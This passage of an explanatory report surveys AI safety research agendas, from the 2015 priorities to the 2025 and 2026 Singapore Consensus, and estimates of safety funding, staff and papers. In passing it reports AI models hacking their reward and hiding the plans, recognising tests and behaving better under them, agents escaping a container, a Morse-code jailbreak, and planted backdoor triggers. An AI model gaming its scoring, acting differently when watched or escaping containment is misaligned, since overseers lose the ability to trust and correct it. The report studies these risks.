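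In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury then promised the institute an additional £120 million in October. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported the same sum after the Budget on 28 October. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by £40 million, or about 60 percent.

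The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described growing pressure on governments after security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On 22 October, two days before Britain's announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

The institute gets less than a fifth of a package worth over £600 million. Much of the rest is for defending Britain against threats that AI may make worse, or for supporting British AI companies. The package includes £165 million to protect against biological threats, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

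HM Treasury also promised another £23 million over three years to the AI Economics Institute, a public body that studies AI's effects on jobs, growth and living standards. The money is for the economic questions that came first on the 2015 list and that private funders of AI safety mostly did not fund.

### Who wrote the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government helped researchers agree on which AI safety research funders should support. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met at a conference in Singapore to discuss research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting list.

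A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft. The committee included Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 research-priorities document, as well as Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs, and on more than a dozen earlier research lists. The committee then revised the draft over several rounds of comments from participants.

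Those participants came from a much wider range of institutions than the people behind the 2015 document. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, from government institutes in Britain, Japan and Korea, from several Chinese universities and laboratories, and from MIRI and CSER. They all contributed as individuals, so the list does not commit their employers. "Consensus" is also a strong word for a text that a committee drafted and participants commented on. FLI had at least required a set level of support for each of its Asilomar principles.

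Song and colleagues explained why rivals might cooperate on some of this research. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. Similarly, an AI company may want its competitors to know about a dangerous ability it found in a new model. Sharing is harder for some other kinds of research. Song and colleagues acknowledged that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. A safety method that makes a product more reliable also gives its owner a commercial advantage, and so a reason to keep it secret.

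### The three parts of the list

The first part is about assessing risk. Developers need to find out what a model can do, how likely it is to do it and what effect this would have. One method is an uplift study, which compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. Suppose 10 of 100 people complete a difficult laboratory task without the model, and 15 of another 100 do so with it. The measured uplift is 5 percentage points, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 9 points, so the model may have made no difference. Larger groups would give a clearer answer but would cost more.

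It is even harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. After one model was released, researchers found that it consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Its developers had presumably tested ordinary requests. Song and colleagues concluded that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour.

The second part covers building trustworthy systems. Developers have to specify what a system should do, design it to do that, and check whether it does. Song and colleagues suggested avoiding at least one of three properties that are dangerous together: autonomy, generality and high ability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at its task but easy to control because it does only that task and takes no actions of its own. A robotic lawn mower acts by itself but is also easy to control because it can do very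 little. A system with all three properties would be the hardest to control but also the most useful to many customers, which makes this advice difficult for a company to follow.

Another method in this part is to give a model a known fault on purpose, much as medical researchers give mice a disease in order to study it. For example, researchers can train a model to behave badly only when it sees a secret phrase, then check whether a safety test detects the fault. This shows whether the test can catch one kind of bad behaviour, but a fault that arises by itself might look quite different.

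The third part covers keeping control after deployment, including monitoring, off-switches, ways for weaker systems to supervise stronger ones, and hardware that can report or block what someone runs on it. Song and colleagues wanted researchers to combine several safeguards and estimate how well they work together. That estimate depends heavily on whether the safeguards share a weakness. If three safeguards each stop 90 percent of dangerous actions and fail independently, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a model can hide 5 percent of its dangerous actions from all three, at least 50 in 1,000 get through.

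### What changed between 2015 and 2025

| Subject | 2015 document | 2025 Singapore Consensus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete goals | Validity | Specification, with cases from real models | Survived |
| Systems that resist shutdown | Long-term control | Off-switches and corrigibility | Survived |
| Containing AI systems | Long-term security | A short item under control | Survived |
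| Formal proof | First of four technical headings | Brief items on guarantees and verification | Shrank |
| Theory of ideal reasoning | Several long-term topics | A few sentences | Shrank |
| Jobs, law and ethics | Opening sections | Mostly outside the scope | Mostly gone |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Only a mention of secure test-beds | A main topic of risk assessment | New |
| Language models | Absent | Jailbreaks, false statements and written reasoning | New |

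The later list keeps some of the earlier one's wording. Both use the same two questions to distinguish verification from validation, and both quote a warning from the 1990s that society will reject autonomous agents unless they can be made safe. Russell and Tegmark helped write both, so the overlap is weaker evidence that the 2015 document chose the right problems than it would be if a separate group had arrived at the same list.

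Better evidence comes from what happened to the problems. In 2015 Russell and colleagues could only predict that capable systems would manipulate their rewards, but by 2025 Song and colleagues could cite a model that wrote "let's hack" before exploiting flaws in how its programming work was scored. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

Formal proof became less prominent even though it had strong supporters on the committee. Russell, Tegmark and Bengio had all co-authored a 2024 paper in favour of AI with guaranteed safety. The main difficulty is that a proof needs an exact description of what the system should do, and few people could write one for a chatbot that has to be helpful without helping someone poison others. A large neural network also has no obvious modules, so engineers can't check it one module at a time as the 2015 document had suggested.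 Song and colleagues judged that current methods could not give strong guarantees about how the most advanced models behave.

They still saw uses for proof outside the model itself, such as checking code that an AI system has written. They also hoped to turn some of what a model has learned into ordinary programs that people can verify. A physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually write a program that does it, but she can't write down how she recognises her mother. Researchers may be able to prove things about knowledge that can be written as a program long before they can do so for knowledge that can't.

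Tests for dangerous capabilities are new because the systems that need them are new. The designers of a robot vacuum cleaner know what it can do, even if they are wrong about what it will do. A language model learns from a vast amount of text, and its developers may not know that it can help with a cyberattack until someone tries. Models that anyone can download raise another problem that Russell and colleagues did not discuss. A developer can train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but a user can often undo this with a few dozen steps of further training.

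Jobs and law dropped out as research topics partly because Song and colleagues limited themselves to technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. They did ask for studies of AI's effects on labour, inequality and education. But a government that funded only the research on this list would pay for measuring those effects and for very little research on what to do about them.

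The 2025 Singapore research list has three sentences on containment. Russell and colleagues had called for research on containers for AI systems ten years earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped their container and broke into Hugging Face.

### The 2026 update

A second meeting in Singapore, in May 2026, brought together people from 13 countries. Afterwards, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which added a fourth part on societal resilience, a topic that had taken up a single paragraph the year before. They gave growing misuse and malfunctions as the reason. The new part covers ways to limit the damage when prevention fails, such as faster repair of software flaws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

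The change makes sense for models that anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues estimated that these are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. If a company finds that its new model can help people attack hospitals' computers, hospitals may have less than a year before a similar model is available without effective safeguards. After that, research on preventing misuse of the first model would do little to protect them, but better defences would still help.

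Bengio and colleagues also gave more attention to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Companies increasingly use models to monitor and test their own models, and people may struggle to check the result. In a companion report on AI agents, Bengio and colleagues recommended ten principles, including "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs. For example, an agent that books flights may need access to someone's calendar but not to the company's payroll. They considered some of these practices well established but thought research on systems of many interacting agents was still at an early stage.

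The update is more useful to a funder than the 2015 document because it names the most urgent research in each of several policy areas and sometimes identifies an obstacle other than a lack of research. For preventing AI-generated sexual abuse material, Bengio and colleagues thought the science was comparatively mature and the main problem was getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. They also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, paying for better methods will achieve little in those cases unless developers have stronger reasons to use the ones they already have.

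### Where the evidence is thin

The Singapore lists set out what researchers should study, and the International AI Safety Report reviews what they already know. Twenty-nine national governments backed the report by 2026. Its 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma", which Song and colleagues discussed. Governments that act on early signs of a danger may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for clear evidence, it may be too late to protect people. Aviation and nuclear engineers face a similar problem with accidents that have never happened. They estimate the risk by working through possible chains of failures, which few AI developers do yet.

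There was especially little evidence about loss of control. The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time could not cause it, but experts disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought it was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the result would be so severe. More experiments on current models can show whether they try to avoid oversight, but can't establish how more capable future models will behave.

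The February 2026 edition added a problem with the experiments. Bengio and colleagues cite its finding that some advanced models can recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

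Suppose a model behaves badly in 2 percent of real tasks, but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see bad behaviour in only 0.2 percent of tests. If the next version recognises 99 percent of tests, that rate falls to 0.02 percent, and the model looks ten times safer even though it behaves just as badly for its users. Testers could make this mistake no matter how many tests they ran.

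Bengio and colleagues suggested making tests harder to game, removing clues that a model is being tested, and watching for suspicious behaviour during the tests. Developers could also compare test results with records of real use, though they would have to recognise bad behaviour in those records and protect users' privacy. Even with these measures, a more capable model might still find a clue that the testers missed.

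## How much research there is now, and whether the calls caused it

Nobody publishes official statistics on AI safety research. The estimates come from people who added up budgets, went through organisations' websites or sorted thousands of papers, and they disagree about what belongs in the field. Every count has risen steeply since the early calls, but the calls may not have caused the rise.

### Spending and staff

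*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the website of Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, gives the most detailed figures for the early years. It covers organisations that explicitly tried to reduce the existential risk from superintelligent machines. They spent an estimated $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. MIRI and FHI did almost all of the work in 2014, but by 2016 more than 50 organisations had a programme of some kind.

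The figures leave out computer scientists who worked on verification or control but didn't think of themselves as part of AI safety. Company spending is a rough guess that assumes about $300,000 a year for each researcher. The spending totals may also exaggerate the growth in research, because several people moved from nonprofits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where the same researcher could cost about ten times as much.

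*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million. Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million more that year, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. If none of this money overlaps, the two sums come to about $410 million, more than 200 times the 2014 total. But donors' commitments often cover several years, and neither sum includes what companies spend on their own research.

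Adding research organisations' budgets to these sums would count some money twice. FAR.AI, for example, obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and Coefficient was one of its main supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Counts of people avoid that problem but have others. They usually use full-time equivalents, each equal to one person's full-time work. The best-known counts are about 400 in 2022 (300 in technical research and 100 in policy, advocacy and similar work) and about 1,100 in 2025 (600 in technical research and 500 in the other work). The same person made both by looking at organisations' websites, LinkedIn pages and publications, then making an intuitive guess for each organisation.

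Readers soon found mistakes in the 2025 list. One organisation appeared twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Russell's centre at Berkeley was listed with 10, but a member put the number at about 18. A Cambridge institute was listed with 25, but someone who worked there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Many Chinese groups were missing. The 2025 list also includes older organisations that the 2022 count had missed, so the field probably grew by less than the difference between the two totals. About 240 of the 645 technical staff on the 2025 list worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The other 400 or so worked at organisations that already existed at the time of the 2022 count, which found 300.

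The largest gap is inside the AI companies. The 2025 list has only 85 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted more kinds of work, such as keeping chatbots from harming users' mental health, and included people who report software bugs for a reward. Using its figure for the companies would raise the 2025 total to about 1,400.

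Even that may be too low. In Mint's version of the column, Anthropic objected that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low. None of the three offered an alternative figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are right.

The only evidence of the field's size in 2026 is indirect. AI safety fellowship programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them during the year, more than the total number of people in the 2025 count. But fellowships are short, and if they last three months on average, 2,250 fellows do as much work as about 560 people employed all year. Many fellows will then look for jobs that may not exist.

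### Papers

Papers are easier to count than people, and the count can be repeated every year. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified each paper, based on its title and abstract, as mainly about the safety of advanced AI or not.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects |
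|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found nearly the same pattern at ten conferences, including some on language and on AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025. The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence because they share three conferences and both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But Silva also tried a model from another family, which agreed in 98 percent of cases on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all.

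The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, reported a much smaller share, even though it defines safety research far more broadly. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 percent of AI research. Its definition includes work on unwanted bias, on explaining a system's decisions, and on making systems handle unfamiliar data, so a paper on helping a car's camera see through fog could count.

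The share is small because ETO compares these articles with AI research of every kind, not just papers at leading conferences. Medical uses of AI alone produced nearly 200,000 English-language articles between 2019 and 2024, about a tenth of all AI research, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. A hospital's paper on finding tumours in scans lowers safety's share in ETO's figures but would rarely appear at ICML. The largest share, one in eight, comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. These shares can all be right because they cover different sets of papers.

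A field can also grow quickly while its share of all research barely changes. ETO found that the number of safety articles published each year rose 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, to a little over four times its earlier level. If all AI research doubled over the same period, safety's share would only about double. For example, 100 safety papers out of 10,000 AI papers (1 percent) would become about 400 out of 20,000 (2 percent).

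The leading conferences have grown even faster over the longer term. Five of them published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), though one of the five did not meet in 2014, which exaggerates the increase a little. A subject that grew tenfold over those years only kept the same share of papers. Safety grew much faster than that, but in Silva's count it added about 1,250 papers a year between 2020 and 2025, while all other subjects added nearly 12,000.

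Counts of conference papers leave out blog posts, workshop papers and technical reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work. Silva found that 72 percent of conference papers on safety were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers in six years dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although people usually cite these dangers when they ask for money.

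That last figure is shaky, however. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 55 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities, while Silva found 11. The first count includes 2026, which explains part of the difference. The rest probably comes from how each language model sorted papers that fit several headings. For example, a test for whether a model will help make a weapon could also count as red-teaming.

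Counts of what companies publish are even harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used the titles of blog posts and papers to estimate the share of each company's research that was about safety. The share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, but the fall may only mean that Anthropic started to publish more about its products.

### One dollar in 725

Funding for safety research looks tiny next to investment in AI. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, and Amazon and Google's parent company later raised their plans. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI investment in 2026 was on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to its AI work that year, or about $1 for every $725 in the four companies' original plans.

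This comparison is striking but not very informative. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that will last for years and mostly serve customers, some of whom don't use AI, while safety grants pay largely for people. The companies' safety teams also run their experiments on the same chips, so the $725 billion includes some spending on safety research. If chips became cheaper, the ratio would improve even if nobody did more research.

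A better comparison would be between safety research and all research. On Glass.ai's figures, about 3.4 percent of staff at the four AI companies worked on safety, but the other 96.6 percent include lawyers and salespeople. If half of the 11,000 employees did technical work, including nearly all the safety staff, safety's share of technical staff would be about 7 percent. The best measure would be safety's share of researchers' time and of research computing power, under one definition that stayed the same from year to year, but only the companies have those numbers.

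Even an exact ratio would not show whether safety needs more money. A problem can receive 1 percent of a budget and have all the money it can use, or receive 30 percent and still be far from solved. The $725 billion is a better guide to urgency, because it gives some idea of how fast the systems that need to be safe are likely to improve.

### Three possible causes

The letters and grants of 2014 and 2015 may have started the growth, or it may have depended mainly on a few large donors, regardless of the letters. Researchers may also have turned to safety because the arrival of capable language models gave them something to worry about and experiment on. Each of these causes would have produced growth at a different time and among different people.

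| Cause | Growth to expect | What the counts show |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and first grants | A rise between 2015 and 2018, mostly among signatories and grant winners | Spending almost quadrupled from 2014 to 2016, but the three conferences accepted only 9 safety papers in 2019 |
| A few large donors | A steady rise from about 2017, mostly among people the donors paid | About 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers have a known link to a safety organisation or funder |
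| Capable language models | A jump after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mostly among newcomers | Safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, and most of the growth came from outside the safety organisations |

The 2017 guest post credits FLI's grants with the growth of small technical projects. Its underlying data show that spending rose by about $1.5 million in 2015, before most of FLI's grant winners had started. Nearly all of that increase came from MIRI and the first safety researchers at companies. Spending rose by another $3.3 million in 2016. FLI's winners accounted for about $2.3 million of that year's total and roughly two-thirds of the increase.

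These sums rest on the assumption that each winner spent 37 percent of the grant in 2016. FLI also paid for the project that produced the estimates. Even if the assumption is somewhat wrong, the grants were still the largest new source of money that year. Open Philanthropy's review suggests that some of the work would have happened without the grants.

Nine conference papers in 2019 is a low count after four years, but the method of counting may have missed early work. The language model identified papers using today's descriptions of research on the safety of advanced AI, and a paper on inferring goals from behaviour might not have mentioned safety in its abstract. FLI's winners alone had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers by April 2017. Still, the low count shows that safety was not yet a recognised subject at the main conferences.

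Open Philanthropy clearly mattered more than any other donor. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers from 2019 to 2026, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, and 8 for FLI. But those 120 are only about one safety paper in twenty, and the share of papers with a link to any of the safety organisations or funders fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026.

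The number of papers with such a link rose thirtyfold, while the number without one rose from 4 to about 800. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* notes that its search probably missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, but correcting for that would change this comparison very little.

The donors may still have influenced many of the other 800 papers. A student who has never heard of Open Philanthropy might use a benchmark that one of its grantees built, or learn about the subject from a course it funded. Tracing which papers the newcomers cite would help settle this, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists it as future work.

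Researchers submit papers to these conferences about half a year ahead, so 2024 was the first year in which nearly all the papers came in well after ChatGPT's release. Safety's share rose from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 4.2 percent in 2024. Silva found a similar rise, from 1.5 to 4.0 percent, and a shift in safety research from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. This shift makes sense if models were the cause, because by 2024 a student could download and study a system that gives dangerous advice, which she couldn't have done in 2015.

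AI safety research has grown quickly in China, where the letters and the donors had less reach, but this seems to reflect the growth of Chinese AI research in general rather than any special interest in safety. ETO's *AI safety* reports that articles with Chinese authors rose by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, while those with American authors rose by 66 percent. The Chinese growth factor was therefore 2.8 times the American one (4.65/1.66). The ratio was similar, at 2.9, for research on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, where ETO reports increases of 268 percent for China and 28 percent for the United States.

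The effects of the models and the later letters can't be separated by date alone, because GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British institute all date from 2023. A doctoral student who chose a safety topic at the end of that year could have done so because of any of them. The signatories were also reacting to new models, so some of the letters' effect was probably due to the models. The calls of 2015 came about nine years before the jump, so they could have contributed to it only through the people and institutions they had helped to establish.

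### What people in the field credit

Musk said he donated $10 million because of the signatures on the 2015 letter, and Open Philanthropy gave the Puerto Rico conference as a reason for ranking AI higher. Open Philanthropy then funded the student project that became MATS, which led 48 of the safety papers at the three conferences, more than any other organisation. At least some of today's research can therefore be traced to the Puerto Rico conference.

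The 48 papers are about 2 percent of the total, though, and the calls were not their only cause. Karnofsky had long thought AI risk important, and conversations with technical friends might have led him to fund work on it a little later anyway.

Others credit something other than the letter. The 2017 guest post dates the field's rapid growth from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out before the letter. Selman thought his colleagues had changed their minds mainly because machines had learned to see and hear. Amodei began with faults in products he was building. People can misjudge what influenced them, and a donor has some reason to cite a list of famous scientists instead of a book or a friend. Even so, these accounts make it unlikely that everything depended on the letter.

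The letter could have mattered a great deal even if the field would have appeared without it. A curve fitted to the staff counts gives growth of about 21 percent a year in technical research. If the letter only made that growth start two years earlier, the field would be 1.21² ≈ 1.46 times as large at any later date, with 600 technical staff in 2025 compared with about 410 without the letter.

If the 240 people at organisations founded since 2023 would have come anyway because of the models, the head start applies only to the other 360, who would otherwise have numbered about 246. In that case, the field would have had about 486 people without the letter, so the letter made it only 23 percent larger.

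The 21 percent figure is doubtful because the person who fitted the curve gave every organisation its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. Nobody can observe the two years either, because that would require knowing what Musk, Russell and Open Philanthropy would have done without the letter, and they may not know themselves.

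### Whether the warnings sped up AI

The early warnings may also have helped to produce what they warned about, because people who worried about AI founded two of the companies that now compete hardest to build it. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. According to Mint, they said the purchase represented dangerous corporate control of AI and that they would build AI to "benefit humanity". In 2021 Amodei left OpenAI, which he thought had become too commercial, to co-found Anthropic.

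The 2015 letter is not much to blame for OpenAI's founding. Google had bought DeepMind a year before the letter came out, so Musk and Altman already had their reason to start OpenAI. Musk spoke at the Puerto Rico conference eleven months before OpenAI was founded, but that does not show that the conference gave him the idea. More plausibly, the same worry led him both to fund safety research and to start a laboratory.

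OpenAI probably brought forward the commercial race in AI, by an unknown amount, even if it did less to bring forward the science. Google already had the researchers, chips and money to build large language models, but it offered the public a chatbot only after ChatGPT had become a success.

Another defence is that cautious people inside a leading company can influence what it does. This was Open Philanthropy's reason for its $30 million grant to OpenAI. But a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that by August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. People who leave can still warn the public, but they no longer take part in decisions about training and release.

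Learning from human preferences is a clearer case of safety research with commercial value. It helped turn language models into popular chatbots, whose success attracted investment, and some of that investment paid for more capable models.

People usually reply that companies would have found the method anyway, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. If that would have taken another year, safety researchers brought the chatbot boom forward by at most a year. The earlier boom left less time to prepare, but it let researchers start sooner on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. The sharp rise in safety papers after ChatGPT suggests that this benefit is real. The earlier start was better overall only if a year of research with such systems is worth more than a year of preparation without them, which people who expect a breakthrough from theory will doubt.

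Some critics go further, as in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. In the discussion, one reader asked whether it would really be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind worked on safety. The reply was that it depends on the work. In other industries, engineers first define narrowly what a machine is for, who will use it and where. On this view, a safety team that tries to restrict a product's uses is doing something valuable, while a team that makes a general-purpose system acceptable to more customers may be helping the company to expand. The distinction is useful, but the criticism of the second team is too harsh if the company would have released the system anyway.

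Research can also appear to improve safety without doing so. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined dozens of models and safety benchmarks and found that scores on many of them closely tracked the models' general capabilities. For example, a benchmark might measure honesty by asking about common misconceptions. A larger model gets more facts right, so it scores higher, and its developer can announce progress on safety when all it did was train a larger model.

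The more strongly safety scores correlate with general capability, the more serious the problem is. At a correlation of 0.9, differences in capability account for 81 percent (0.9²) of the variation in safety scores, which leaves 19 percent for everything else, including any work on safety. But a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since scores assigned at random would also be uncorrelated with capability.

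This finding is weaker evidence for the charge that safety work sped up AI. Capable models do well on many safety tests, but that correlation doesn't show that safety work made them more capable. An improvement that comes from a larger model can also still be useful. A chatbot that knows more medicine, for example, may give fewer people dangerous advice. But companies already have a reason to make such improvements, so a donor who pays for them probably adds little. The rising number of safety papers therefore overstates the growth of research that would not otherwise happen, though nobody knows by how much.

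Silva's counts of papers do not support another fear among critics, that safety has pushed aside research on the harm AI already does. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share stayed at about 5 to 7 percent, although safety papers overtook them in 2025.

Silva objects to what safety researchers leave out. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 8 mentioned race in their abstracts and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions place most work on social bias under ethics. But some of the research missing from the safety literature is about safety measures themselves. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models less offensive, work badly for speakers of African American English. Their abstracts presented this as an ethics problem, so a researcher who follows only the safety literature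 could easily miss it and build the same fault into the next filter.
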